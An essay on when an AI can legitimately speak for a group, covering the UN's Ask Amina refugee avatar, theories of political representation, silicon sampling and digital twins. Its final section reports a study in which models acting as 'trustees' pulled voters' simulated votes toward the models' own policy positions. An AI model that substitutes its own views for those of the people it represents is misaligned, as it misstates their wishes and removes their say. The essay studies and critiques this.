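# When Can an AI Legitimately Speak for a Group?

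## What it means to speak for a group, and how models came to do it

Group simulation means using a language model, a program that writes text by predicting which words come next, to produce answers as if from members of a named group. The group might be women over 60, a political party, a nationality or the residents of a single town. Pollsters, market researchers, political campaigns and aid agencies have tried it, mostly because asking real people is slow and costly, and in some places dangerous. The deployer is whoever sets up a simulation and decides how to use its output. Political theorists have long argued over what entitles one person to speak for others. Their arguments are now relevant to software because a simulated answer can take the place of a member's own answer in a planning meeting or a funding appeal.

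### Ask Amina

In May 2025 the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research, a think tank within the UN, presented two talking avatars. Ask Amina plays a middle-aged woman in the Metche refugee camp in eastern Chad, where most residents are Masalit people who fled the war in Darfur. Ask Abdalla plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Darfur. Neither copies a real person. According to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025), the project grew out of a class on AI and conflict prevention that Eduardo Albrecht, a senior fellow at the centre, taught at Columbia University.

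*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes how Amina was built. A commercial service, HeyGen, supplies the face and voice and runs on an OpenAI model. A separate program, which Albrecht calls an "anthropologist agent", collects and sorts several dozen surveys, reports and articles from UN agencies, charities and think tanks, and about as many cultural items, including folklore, religious texts, local news and diaspora forums. When a user asks a question, the system finds relevant passages in that collection, and the model writes a reply in the character of a woman with Amina's profile. Albrecht's list of sources includes no new interviews with people in Metche. He notes that internet access in the region is very limited, so much of the online material comes from nearby towns and from Sudanese people abroad.

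The team tested the avatar with 20 questions from four surveys that they had kept out of the document collection. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among the real respondents. Amina got 16 right, or 80 per cent. In one of the misses, 96.4 per cent of the people surveyed had been vaccinated against measles, but Amina replied that it had no records and was not sure. In another, 77 per cent of the women had never had any schooling, but Amina claimed to have had some.

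The answers, which Albrecht prints in full, suggest that the score is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. Two of the 20 questions ask whether the refugees are mostly women and children, and two more rely on the same figure for dependence on food aid. When asked which of four hazards it had met on the journey to Chad, Amina named three and was marked correct. The scoring rule also credits an avatar for matching any majority, however small. Amina said it had borrowed money, as 58 per cent of respondents had, and the score doesn't reflect the other 42 per cent. In other places the score may understate Amina's accuracy. Seven questions came from surveys dated 2021, but Amina told a reporter for 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* that it had fled in June 2023. Three of the four misses are among those seven, so they may reflect a different population of refugees rather than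 a bad portrait of this one. Albrecht cautions that the sample is small, that the avatar's replies can change when a user repeats a question, and that nobody outside the company can tell whether the surveys were in the underlying model's training data.

Albrecht argues for trying it anyway because the surveys aid agencies use now have their own problems. In a war zone or an epidemic, they take time and put staff at risk. The interpreters are often untrained, and people may adjust their answers when the person asking controls the food. He argues that simulated answers should supplement surveys where possible, and may be better than no data where no survey can be done.

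The aid workers, mediators and development experts at a workshop on the avatars were not persuaded. One asked what the point of an artificial refugee was when millions of actual refugees "can tell their stories as real human beings". Others worried that avatars would reinforce staff biases, or would "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reported these objections and accepted much of the criticism. Albrecht wrote that such avatars could distance decision-makers from the people in the camps and should only complement direct contact, but that the sector might lose the chance to shape the technology if it waited for companies to finish it. He told 404 Media, "We're just playing around with the concept," and described the avatars as a kind of straw man, meant to provoke criticism that would expose their weaknesses. His colleague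 Eleonore Fournier-Tombs added that somebody was going to deploy such agents in humanitarian work, probably with a company and without much thought about principles.

These replies defend the experiment better than they answer the participant's question. The argument from missing data applies to places nobody can reach, but agencies had surveyed the refugees in Chad. The team could mark Amina's answers only because those surveys existed.

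### Speaking about, speaking as, speaking for

Amina sometimes speaks about the group and sometimes as a member of it. The avatar told its testers that "nearly 90 per cent of the refugees here are women and children". An aid official could have written the same sentence, and it is either true or false. (The 404 Media reporter found Amina's replies generic, as if they came from UN reports.) The avatar also said that it had three children, the eldest of school age. Those children don't exist, so we can only ask whether a real resident might well have said the same thing.

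Speaking for the group is different. In a staged dialogue with Abdalla, the commander, Amina called for more food, clean water and healthcare, and said that "the suffering we face as refugees can't be ignored". Albrecht suggests that the avatar's quick answers could help make a case to donors about whose needs come first. A donor who accepted the answers as such a case would be treating them as the refugees' own claim.

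A sentence's wording does not show which kind of speech it is. "We depend on food assistance, but it's not enough" could be background for a new staff member, a line in a training exercise, or a plea in a funding appeal. As background, it fails if it is false, and in the exercise, it fails if no refugee would talk that way. In the appeal, it can be true and lifelike and still fail, because nobody in the camp gave the speaker standing to make it. The political theorist Thomas Fossen makes a related distinction, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*: a picture represents what it depicts, while an elected official represents voters by acting for them. An avatar that talks in the first person plural makes it very easy to slip from depicting a group to acting for it.

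### The parts of an act of representation

According to the same encyclopedia entry, political representation has seven parts on almost any theory. Ask Amina has all seven, though some are hard to identify precisely.

| Part | In the case of Ask Amina |
|---|---|
| The representative | The avatar, or the research centre that runs it |
| The represented | Residents of Metche; perhaps all Sudanese refugees in Chad |
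| What the representative conveys | Living conditions, needs, a few opinions |
| The activity | Answering survey questions, arguing with a simulated commander |
| The setting | A public website and a workshop; potentially a donor briefing |
| The audience | Aid workers, diplomats, journalists, donors |
| What drops out | Minority answers, and whatever the surveyors never asked |

The top row causes the most trouble. If the avatar is the representative, the representative has no stake in the camp and nothing to lose by misdescribing it. If the centre is the representative, an office in New York is speaking in the voice of a woman in Chad. The audience matters too, since the same reply affects a trainee and a donor differently.

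### Four views of what a representative is

Most modern discussion of representation starts from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. In her basic definition, to represent something absent is to make it present again. She identified four views of how this happens, each with its own standard for judging representatives.

The formalistic view defines representation by the representative's position, which involves authorization and accountability. Authorization is the process by which the represented give someone the standing to act for them. Accountability is the representative's duty to explain itself and the power of the represented to sanction or remove it. The view has no standard for how well a representative does the job, only for whether it holds the position properly and whether anyone can hold it to account. Albrecht recommends that refugee-led organisations from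 Darfur review and approve a persona like Amina, but he reports no such approval for Amina.

Descriptive representation means standing for a group by resembling it. A legislature with the same share of farmers as the country represents farmers in this sense, whatever it does. The standard is how accurately the representative resembles the group, which is what the 80 per cent score measures.

A flag or a monarch represents a nation symbolically, through what it means to people. The test of this kind of representation is whether the people represented accept the symbol, meaning that it evokes the right response in them. Testing Amina this way would require asking people in Metche what they think of it, and Albrecht does not report that anyone did.

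Substantive representation concerns what a representative does for people. Pitkin describes it as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them", and on this view we judge a representative by whether the policies it advances serve their interests. Theorists disagree about whether those interests are whatever people say they want or something an outsider could identify. Either way, judging Amina would require evidence about food, water and safety in the camp, which a comparison of survey answers cannot provide.

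Pitkin thought that many quarrels about representatives arise because people judge a claim based on one view of representation by the standard of another. The workshop seems to be an example. Albrecht had measured how closely the avatar resembled the people it was meant to represent, but the participants were asking who gets to speak for them. HeyGen ran the avatar on GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. A better model might well score 95 per cent, but that would not answer the participants' question. Approval from every refugee organisation in Darfur would not have corrected the avatar's reply about measles, either.

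### Opinions, interests and perspectives

Even a representative with the right standing needs something to convey, which the political theorist Iris Marion Young divided into opinions, interests and perspectives. Opinions are people's values, principles and priorities. Interests are whatever determines their prospects in life, above all material resources. A perspective is the set of social meanings that comes with a position in society, and it shows in the questions a person thinks to ask. Two women in Metche might have different opinions about whether schools or clinics should come first, and different interests because only one of them needs a certain medicine. They might still share a perspective that leads both to ask who decides which families get a ration card, a question that might not occur to someone who has never queued for one.

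The test of Amina was narrow by this division, because nearly all of its 20 questions concern circumstances, such as whether the household depends on food aid and whether relatives remain in Sudan. Only two clearly call for an opinion, one on the biggest challenge facing children and the other a rating of the protection and education available. The team marked the first of these against the share of children with no access to school, which is also a circumstance. So the 80 per cent is very weak evidence of whether the avatar had the refugees' opinions right. This may matter a good deal, because *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) found that models keep group differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flatten or even reverse differences in attitudes. The test also could not detect perspective, because the agencies wrote every question and the avatar only answered.

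### Two senses of "legitimate"

The word "legitimate" has a moral use and a factual one. In the moral use, a legitimate representative has the right to speak for the group, whatever anyone believes. In the factual use, common in social science, a representative is legitimate if people believe it has that right and act accordingly. Theorists, including Jane Mansbridge, sometimes call this de facto legitimacy. She argues that where a group has faced discrimination in the past, representatives from that group can increase it.

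People can easily be wrong about whether a representative is legitimate. Refugees might accept the avatar Amina because they had been shown only its best answers, or distrust a camp committee that they had elected fairly. It also matters whose belief is counted, because donors can come to trust an avatar that the people in the camp have never heard of.

Both senses appear in Albrecht's *AI Agents in Global Governance* (2025). He writes that participation "is itself a right", and that communities that see AI proxies replacing them could lose trust in international institutions. The claim about trust is a prediction that can be checked, and the claim about a right doesn't depend on whether that prediction comes true. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues similarly that people have "not only opinions but political standing". A perfect simulation might reproduce their opinions, but the standing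 would still belong to the people. The question of when an AI can legitimately speak for a group is a moral one, and what people believe is part of the evidence for answering it.

### How group simulation works

The simplest method is to put a profile in the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes. The deployer describes a person ("a 58-year-old Catholic man in Ohio who left school at 18 and votes Republican"), adds a question with its permitted answers, and tells the model to reply as that person would. Each stand-in is called a simulated respondent. The deployer repeats the request, either with many profiles in the same proportions as the real population or with one profile many times, and counts the answers as a pollster would. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) ran 193 questions 500 times each, with a short text naming the subgroup, and discarded any reply that matched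 none of the permitted answers. If the model's developer allows it, researchers can skip the repetition and read the probability the model assigns to each option.

A questionnaire has to be converted to text before a model can answer it. Where a person would drag a slider, the model gets the slider's labels and numeric range as text, along with an instruction to return one number, as *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) explains. None of this changes the model. Its answers depend on associations between the words in the profile and the words in the answers, which it learned from its training text, whoever wrote that text.

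Training on survey answers changes the model itself. Researchers take records of who gave which answer, have the model predict each one, and adjust its internal numbers to make the recorded answer more probable. After many thousands of rounds, they test it on questions that were not in its training data. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) reviews work by Kim and Lee, who used this method with repeated surveys to fill in the periods when nobody had asked a given question. Others have trained models on country-level results from global surveys of culture. This training ties the output to what real people said, but only to what those who took the survey said on the day they took it.

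Amina relies on retrieval. The deployer assembles a collection of documents, and software finds the passages closest to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The deployer can update the collection without retraining the model, and can in principle trace each reply to the document behind it. But someone has to choose the documents, and in a collection heavy with agency reports, the refugees appear mostly as the agencies described them.

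To create a digital twin, a deployer gives a model the profile of one real, identified person, together with their answers to earlier surveys or the transcript of a long interview, and then asks it new questions. The instruction can be as plain as the one in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026): "Please respond as the persona described above". *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built twins from a long-running German household panel that holds more than 900 questions and answers per person from 2023 alone. Earlier answers and interviews predict what a person will say better than demographics do, according to research that Wang and colleagues review. But they can also reveal who the person is. In one sample, Wang and colleagues found that four demographic facts plus eight earlier answers were enough to single out 90 per cent of respondents. Each twin represents one person,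 so the deployer has to combine the answers of many twins to make a claim about a group.

### Who uses it in 2026

Market-research firms and startups sell synthetic panels that they build from respondents' data. Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation, tested AI twins of its own panel members. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins did a poor job of estimating public opinion, with errors especially common for Republicans and Black adults. Public bodies are interested too. eWeek's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes agencies that model how rural voters might react to a climate law, or how a neighbourhood might react to new zoning.

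Political campaigns have begun to hold focus groups of simulated voters. Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. Novelli thinks a party may reasonably use such a group for internal brainstorming but should not use it to decide whether to enter an alliance.

The UN is also still pursuing the idea. In August 2026 its refugee and children's agencies, with the World Bank and Stanford University, launched a competition called SimulacraBench. MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues explain in *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?* that the organisers withhold the answers to four unpublished surveys of tens of thousands of people in 15 countries, and teams submit models to predict them. A model earns credit for matching people's answers and for reporting its uncertainty accurately.

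## The view that an accurate likeness is enough

When Albrecht scored Amina against real surveys, he used the field's usual standard. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that most researchers judge a model that stands in for people by how closely its answers match the ones people actually gave. As a view of legitimacy, this means that a simulation may speak for a group to the extent that it resembles the group. Who built it and whether anyone in the group agreed to it matter only if they affect the match. The idea is much older than language models, and its early defenders were designing parliaments.

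### The assembly as a map

John Adams wrote in his 1776 pamphlet *Thoughts on Government* that a representative assembly "should be in miniature, an exact portrait of the people at large". In 1789 the French politician Mirabeau told the Estates of Provence that a representative body is like a scale map of the nation and must keep the proportions of the original. Pitkin discusses the map comparison in *The Concept of Representation*. The political scientist Henry Farrell draws on that book in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* to explain why the same ideal appeals to people who build AI.

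A fair election can produce a parliament with almost no tenants in it. Tenants may accept the result and still object that the parliament lacks something they know. A body that matched the country would address this complaint because it would contain that knowledge in the right proportion, and anyone with a census could check the match.

Citizens' assemblies rest on similar reasoning. The organisers draw people by lot, a method called sortition, and often adjust the draw so that the group has the country's mix of ages, incomes and regions. As Farrell describes the argument, the members are entitled to a hearing, though nobody voted for them, because they show roughly what the whole public would have said if someone could have consulted all of it. A defender of simulation can argue that if resemblance is enough for a panel of strangers, it should be enough for a model that resembles the public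 at least as well. A model can also produce a thousand answers for any small minority, whereas a citizens' jury of 20 will probably include nobody from most of them.

Only the part of Adams's argument about information applies to an AI model. He wanted an equal representation so that it would be "the interest of this Assembly to do strict justice". Members who resemble the people have to live under the laws they pass, so the likeness gives them a motive as well as knowledge. A model can match tenants' answers perfectly, but it lacks that motive because no rent increase will ever affect it.

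Any likeness also leaves things out, and somebody has to decide what. The organisers of an assembly choose whether to match the country on religion or housing as well as on age and sex. A deployer has more choices of this kind, most of them less visible. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, examines four: which model to use, how much randomness or reasoning to allow, how much demographic detail to put in the profile, and how to sample answers on the survey's scales. A defender of the view can accept all this and say that the best choices are those that produce the closest match, but that requires a definition of a close match.

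### Algorithmic fidelity

Lisa Argyle and colleagues studied GPT-3, a model now several generations old, in *Out of One, Many* (2022), which *Political Analysis* published in 2023. They argued that the model's bias is fine-grained and varies with demographics because it has learned different associations for different kinds of people. Critics had tended to treat a model's bias as a single slant in everything it writes. Argyle and colleagues argued that a researcher could draw out a particular group's pattern by putting the right profile in the prompt. They called the resulting sets of answers silicon samples.

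Algorithmic fidelity is the degree to which a model's output mirrors the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in real human groups. It concerns patterns across many answers, so a model that gave every simulated voter the same moderate reply might get the national average right and would still have very low fidelity.

Argyle and colleagues set four criteria. The first, a "social science Turing test", is that readers cannot tell generated answers from human ones. Survey respondents had listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans, and GPT-3 produced similar lists from matching profiles. Judges thought that people had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. The second, backward continuity, is that a reader can infer the profile behind an answer. The judges could often guess from a list which party its author supported, whether the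 author was a person or GPT-3.

Forward continuity, the third criterion, requires the answer to follow naturally from the profile in form, tone and content. If a profile describes a churchgoing conservative and ends with "In 2016, I voted for", the model should name a candidate that person would plausibly have voted for. GPT-3's choices matched real votes well overall but poorly for independents. To test the fourth criterion, pattern correspondence, the researchers gave the model all but one of a person's survey answers and had it fill in the last. They then checked whether pairs of answers, such as party and church attendance, were as strongly associated in the simulated data as in the human data.

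These criteria aren't equally good evidence of likeness, because only pattern correspondence compares the output with the group itself. A stereotype can pass the first three, and backward continuity may even favour one, since a caricature of a Republican is easier to identify than a typical Republican. Later tests have given mixed results. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) concludes that fidelity varies across questions and contexts, and *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) finds that samples from GPT-5.4 still diverged meaningfully from human ones.

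### Representing discourses instead of people

Simulations seem particularly weak at estimating how many people hold an opinion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put eight policy questions to 640 simulated Koreans, and the answers differed from real survey results for the same demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. Yet when the simulated citizens debated in groups of six, they produced varied arguments and replied to one another's points. If simulations can express a group's opinions well without estimating how common they are, a defender could drop the claim about numbers and keep the rest.

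Political theory has a version of representation that fits this position. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) argue in *Discursive Representation* that democracies can represent discourses as well as people. A discourse, in their sense, is a shared way of making sense of an issue, including assumptions about what exists, who can act, what motives they have and how they relate to one another, along with favourite metaphors. For example, people who share one discourse about crime see it as a rational choice and favour deterrence, while people who share another look to its social causes and favour social policy. A discourse differs from a demographic group, whose members may hold several discourses, and from an opinion on a single question.

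Dryzek and Niemeyer open with the example of the singer Bono, who said that he represented many people in Africa with no voice, and added, "They haven't asked me to represent them." His claim to represent African people is hard to defend, because nobody elected him and most of them didn't know what he was proposing. Dryzek and Niemeyer think it makes more sense to say that he represented a discourse *of* Africa, one that portrays Africans as victims with a claim on the conscience of the rich.

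One reason to represent discourses is that good decisions need criticism from every relevant angle, and the value of a criticism doesn't depend on how many people share it. The Catholic Church, for example, once appointed a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints, whether or not anyone believed the case. Representing views in proportion to their support can even do harm, because a group that already leans one way tends to move further that way when its members talk. A representative sample of a lopsided public may therefore end up more lopsided than the public. The other reason is that one person can hold several discourses. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a government employee who prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for its rival to protect a job, so the vote reflects the fear for the job and not the moral view.

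They also explain how to find the discourses using Q methodology, a technique for studying how people see an issue. Researchers gather several hundred statements from ordinary talk and select 35 to 60, which participants sort from "most agree" to "most disagree". A statistical procedure called factor analysis then finds groups of people who sorted the statements similarly, and each shared pattern counts as a discourse. Every participant gets a score, or loading, for how closely they fit each discourse. One study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses, including one whose adherents hoped for growth under a disciplined autocracy. The two people who tied for the highest loading on it were a student who described herself as a nonpartisan atheist and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics. A demographic profile would probably not have grouped them together.

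This may be the most defensible form of the likeness view for a model trained on text. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject the picture of such models as intelligent agents and compare them with earlier systems for organising information. These models learn from a record of how people have written about things. The record contains many ways of arguing about refugees or nuclear power, but not a count of who holds each view. A deployer who asks a model to set out the discourses on an issue does not need to invent a persona, such as a woman with three children, and makes a claim that someone could test by running a Q study with real people. Jang and colleagues similarly suggest using simulated debates to bring out arguments and perspectives rather than to simulate a public.

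An aid official who relies on such a likeness might learn that some refugees talk about the camp as a place to wait and others as a place to settle, but not how many hold each view, which the official needs to know to plan schools. The view also treats discourses, rather than people, as what must be represented. Dryzek and Niemeyer grant that discourses need no moral standing beyond that of the people who subscribe to them, and it is people who could go hungry if a donor misunderstands the camp. Nor does the view require those people's consent. Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that their method seems to replace a political process with social science and could empower an unaccountable elite. Their remedies include checking the description of each discourse with the people it is meant to describe, and letting the people who fit a discourse best choose its representative. These remedies require real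 people, so a model cannot provide them on its own.

A model may also have learned a discourse that comes mainly from outside the group it speaks for. The discourse that Bono voiced, for example, may be only weakly present in Africa itself, and the same worry applies to Amina's collection of agency reports. A model is most likely to miss discourses that few people have written down. Dryzek and Niemeyer think marginal discourses are especially important where the dominant ones serve the powerful.

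Simulated debaters also do badly by the two theorists' standard of accountability. Representatives of a discourse may change their minds, but they must justify the change in terms that make sense within that discourse. In Jang and colleagues' debates, between 35 and 50 per cent of the simulated citizens changed sides over three rounds. When the researchers reran the debates without letting the citizens see what the others had said, the groups ended in nearly the same place in five of the six models tested. Much of the movement was therefore not a response to anyone's argument. Restating each citizen's starting position in a single line sharply reduced this movement, but repeating a simulated environmentalist's position doesn't give it reasons to keep that position.

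### Pitkin's objection

Pitkin's more basic objection to likeness applies to people and discourses alike. If representing means resembling, she argued, a representative only has to supply accurate information about the represented, as a map does. But political representatives also vote, bargain and commit other people to things, and they have to answer for it afterwards. However accurate a likeness is, it "entails neither authorization nor accountability". Pitkin thought this explained why theorists of likeness so often say that an assembly's function is to talk rather than to govern. Their view also leaves no room for initiative, since a representative who must reflect existing opinions can't offer new ones.

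Speaking for someone is different from portraying them. A lawyer represents her client before the court, and in her closing speech she also represents him *as* an innocent bystander. Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, points out that the first relation has two terms, the lawyer and the client, while the second has a third, what the client is portrayed as. The prosecutor also portrays the defendant, perhaps more accurately than the defendant's own lawyer does, but this doesn't give the prosecutor the right to enter a plea for him.

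Farrell uses Pitkin's argument against proposals to make AI more democratic. His main example is a 2023 OpenAI call for experiments in which a "broadly representative group" would deliberate about how AI systems should behave. The suggested topics included when a system should criticise public figures, but not who decides on new releases or who gets the money. The results would not bind the company. Farrell objects that the public never delegated anything to such a group, that the group doesn't report back, and that it has probably dispersed before anyone can complain about its conclusions.

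The Pitkin argument is Farrell's own, but it supports a case he makes with the political scientist Hahrie Han in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They contend that many people in the debate about AI and democracy want democracy without politics. They argue that democracy depends on lasting groups that compete for power and learn to compromise, which a momentary sample of opinion can't do. In a theory he calls highly speculative, Farrell adds that resemblance appeals to sincere engineers because they can improve it like any other technical measure, and to more cynical people because a company can collect a panel's conclusions and then ignore them.

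Some citizens' assemblies have had more influence. Dryzek and Niemeyer mention those in British Columbia and Ontario, which framed referendum questions on constitutional reform. But this example supports Pitkin's view more than it undermines it. Those assemblies mattered because governments had given them a defined task and voters would make the final decision, and neither of these came from the assemblies' resemblance to the province. A simulated panel is in a weaker position than the one OpenAI had in mind, whose members could at least have quit or gone to a newspaper.

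### When informing becomes replacing

The defender has a good reply, which is that nobody claims to do more than inform a decision. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), which trains models to act as particular people in group decisions, states that its purpose is simulation and that it does not advocate using the models as "substitutes for human accountability". *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defends simulation as a way of doing social science. Governments routinely use census tables and disease forecasts, which need no mandate from the public to be useful. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is sceptical of silicon sampling but concedes part of the defender's point, accepting that nobody has to talk to voters to predict an election and that language models are excellent for prediction.

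An accurate likeness is enough for many uses. A researcher who tests a confusing question on a model before sending it to real people takes nothing from them. But the same model, with the same fidelity score, can also be used very differently. *Out of One, Many* suggests using silicon samples "prior to or in the absence of human data". Samples used before human data is collected help researchers prepare, but samples used in its absence may replace it. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes "proxy citizens", digital stand-ins for people's preferences in civic processes, which could show policymakers what the public prefers without constant surveys. A deployer who uses proxy citizens this way is no longer adding to what the public said.

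Even if a model could predict an election down to the last vote, we would still hold the election, because votes put someone in office as well as revealing preferences, and voters can change their minds until they cast them, including in response to the prediction. People in a consultation also do more than reveal preferences. They object to the question, refuse an offer, or agree to one on a condition nobody had thought of. A forecast that the residents of a camp would accept relocation is useful to a planner, but it isn't their acceptance, even if it is certain to come true. So one sign of replacement is that the deployer uses the output to settle something that only an act of the group could settle. *Justice After Identity* calls synthetic representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism", a harsh term that seems unfair to a forecast but fits simulated consent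 quite well.

A simulation can also replace a group's members without any claim that they consented, if the deployer uses it as a reason not to ask them. Whether this happens depends on what the deployer would have done without the model. A simulation used in place of a guess displaces nobody. But if the deployer would have run a survey and cut it from the budget because the simulation was available, members of the group have lost a chance to speak, even if the report carries a careful disclaimer.

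That loss eventually undermines the likeness view by its own standard. Recht distinguishes forecasts, which predict a definite outcome such as a count of ballots, from measurements of something vaguer, such as public opinion. An election result exposes a bad forecast, but only real answers, like those the team used to mark Amina's, can expose errors in a simulated survey of refugees. Circumstances in a camp change quickly, so a match last year is weak evidence of a match this year. Even a deployer who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to keep asking real people, because without their answers the deployer can't know how good the likeness still is.

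## The view that a representative must be appointed by the group and act for it

Lawyers and union negotiators get their standing from the people they represent, who appoint them, expect them to work on their behalf and can dismiss them. An agency could keep its simulated refugee up to date by asking the residents of a refugee camp every month what they need, without ever asking them who should speak for them.

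Under Pitkin's formula for substantive representation, an appointee should act in the interest of the people represented and be responsive to them. A negotiator who relays every instruction but secretly works for the employer isn't acting in their interest, and a kindly guardian who never listens isn't responsive. Pitkin thought that the represented must be able to act and judge for themselves, and that a representative must have some discretion. The two may therefore disagree, but this should not be normal, and the representative should explain any disagreement. The formula doesn't require authorization, so an aid agency could satisfy it by serving refugees well and answering their complaints, even if none of them chose it. Anyone who thinks a representative needs a mandate will also require that the group choose its representative.

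### Delegates and trustees

People who agree that voters should choose their representatives still disagree about how closely those representatives must follow the voters' wishes. A delegate carries out the group's stated wishes, like a negotiator whom members have told to refuse any deal without a pension. A trustee acts on their own judgment of what is best for the group. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, in a speech to the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament. He told them that a representative owes voters his judgment, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". By 1780 he had lost so much support in Bristol that he withdrew from that year's election.

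James Madison often appears on the delegate side. *From Delegates to Trustees* introduces the delegate with his definition of representative government as "the delegation of the government" to a few citizens whom the rest elect, and with his warning that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". But in the same essay, Federalist 10, he hoped that an elected body would "refine and enlarge the public views". Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* quotes that phrase to show that Madison, like Burke, expected representatives to improve on public opinion. He wanted lawmakers who used their own judgment but soon had to face the voters again, and such lawmakers fit neither the delegate nor the trustee category.

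In *Representation Rethought*, Andrew Rehfeld (2009) argues that the usual debate conflates a representative's aims, source of judgment and responsiveness. A representative may aim at the good of the whole country or of one part of it, may rely on their own judgment or on someone else's, and may or may not change course at the prospect of reward or punishment. These three two-way distinctions give eight types of representative, and the textbook trustee and delegate are only two of them. Burke's ideal member of Parliament seeks the nation's good, trusts his own judgment and ignores the threat of losing his seat. Madison's lawmaker differs mainly in taking that threat seriously.

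A language model fits some of these distinctions better than others. The deployer largely sets its aims through the instructions. A model that has to predict a nurse's vote is working on her behalf, while one that has to find wording five people can accept is working for all five. (Its developer may also have trained it towards aims that none of them chose, such as avoiding offence.)

The source of judgment is harder to establish. Suppose the nurse has never mentioned fluoride in drinking water, and her agent has to vote on it. The agent might base its vote on her other answers, on what similar people have written, or on the view the model would give if asked for its own. Any of these could lead it to make the same confident statement in her name.

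Responsiveness to sanctions is the feature that fits AI agents worst. A politician may vote differently for fear of losing the next election. A user can correct or delete an agent, but the prospect of deletion isn't what keeps its answers faithful. If threats work on anyone, they work on the company that runs the agent. Mansbridge suggests that voters can rely less on threats if they choose someone who already has their own reasons to do what the voters want, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the selection model. This requires some way to judge a candidate's motives, and the user of a commercial AI model has little evidence for doing so.

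### A representative that leaves the outcome unchanged

Daniel Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind try to define a good digital representative mathematically in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They imagine a procedure that turns what a group's members say into a decision. They consider it too strict to require a model to be a clone of the person it represents, giving every possible sentence the same probability as that person would, because most procedures don't depend on whether someone writes "I agree" or "agreed". This standard is also too lax as a test of a model, because small differences can build up over several rounds.

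Jarrett and colleagues' own standard compares a procedure's outcomes when the real people take part with its outcomes when models take some or all of their places. Each participant has an expected payoff, which measures how much they would like the result on average. The models' score is the largest gap between the two sets of payoffs across all the procedures under consideration. If there is no gap, the models are good representatives, however differently they phrase things. Jarrett and colleagues prove that every clone passes this test, and that other models can pass too if some features of what people say don't affect the result.

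Jarrett and colleagues tried out the idea on data from 1,662 discussions among 2,290 British participants, on questions such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Participants in groups of three to five wrote their opinions, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, everyone criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. They trained models to write only the criticisms, using data from 1,828 of the participants, and tested them on the other 462, who had discussed different questions.

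One participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was given this opinion and the draft. It agreed with the draft but warned against a tax so severe that people would leave. The smaller model, with one billion, wrote that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well", a polite comment that didn't address the participant's worry. The estimated payoffs fell little or not at all when trained models replaced one participant or the whole group, while untrained models did clearly worse.

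Another model estimated those payoffs, and no participant read what the digital representatives had written for them. Jarrett and colleagues accept that the firmest test of a representative is whether the people it represents endorse it, but they leave that test to future work. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but that did not amount to appointing a representative.

A standard based on outcomes can also count a model as representing someone whose views it misstates. On a separate measure, with a model judging the revised statements, replacing one person's criticism with that of the weakest untrained model lowered the score by only 13 per cent, compared with 30 per cent when such models replaced everyone. The researchers attribute the smaller drop to the mediator, which tended to disregard outlying criticisms. If a procedure ignores a lone dissenter, almost anything can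 replace her without changing the result, including a model that says the opposite of what she thinks. She would have good reason to deny that such a model represented her, because Pitkin's requirement of responsiveness concerns how the representative treats her as well as what she ends up with.

### When the model decides what is good for you

Jarrett's models are delegates, or attempts at them. *From Delegates to Trustees* compares delegates with models that use their own judgment. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four models then voted yes or no on policies for each of them. As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after voting each way, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each of the next six five-year periods. A formula combined the six scores into a total for each vote:

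U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later periods count. If α is 1, all six periods count equally, and if it is 0.5, the last counts 1/32 as much as the first. The trustee votes yes if the total for yes is higher. The published results average this method with a simpler one that weighs a single short-term score against a single long-term score.

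On five topics where experts largely agree, trustees that gave weight to the long term generally moved towards the experts' views. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent of profiles to nearly all. On ten contested policies, the trustees moved towards the models' own positions, which the researchers had found by asking each model whether a policy would benefit society, without giving it a voter profile. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

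| Contested policies: votes matching the model's own position | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
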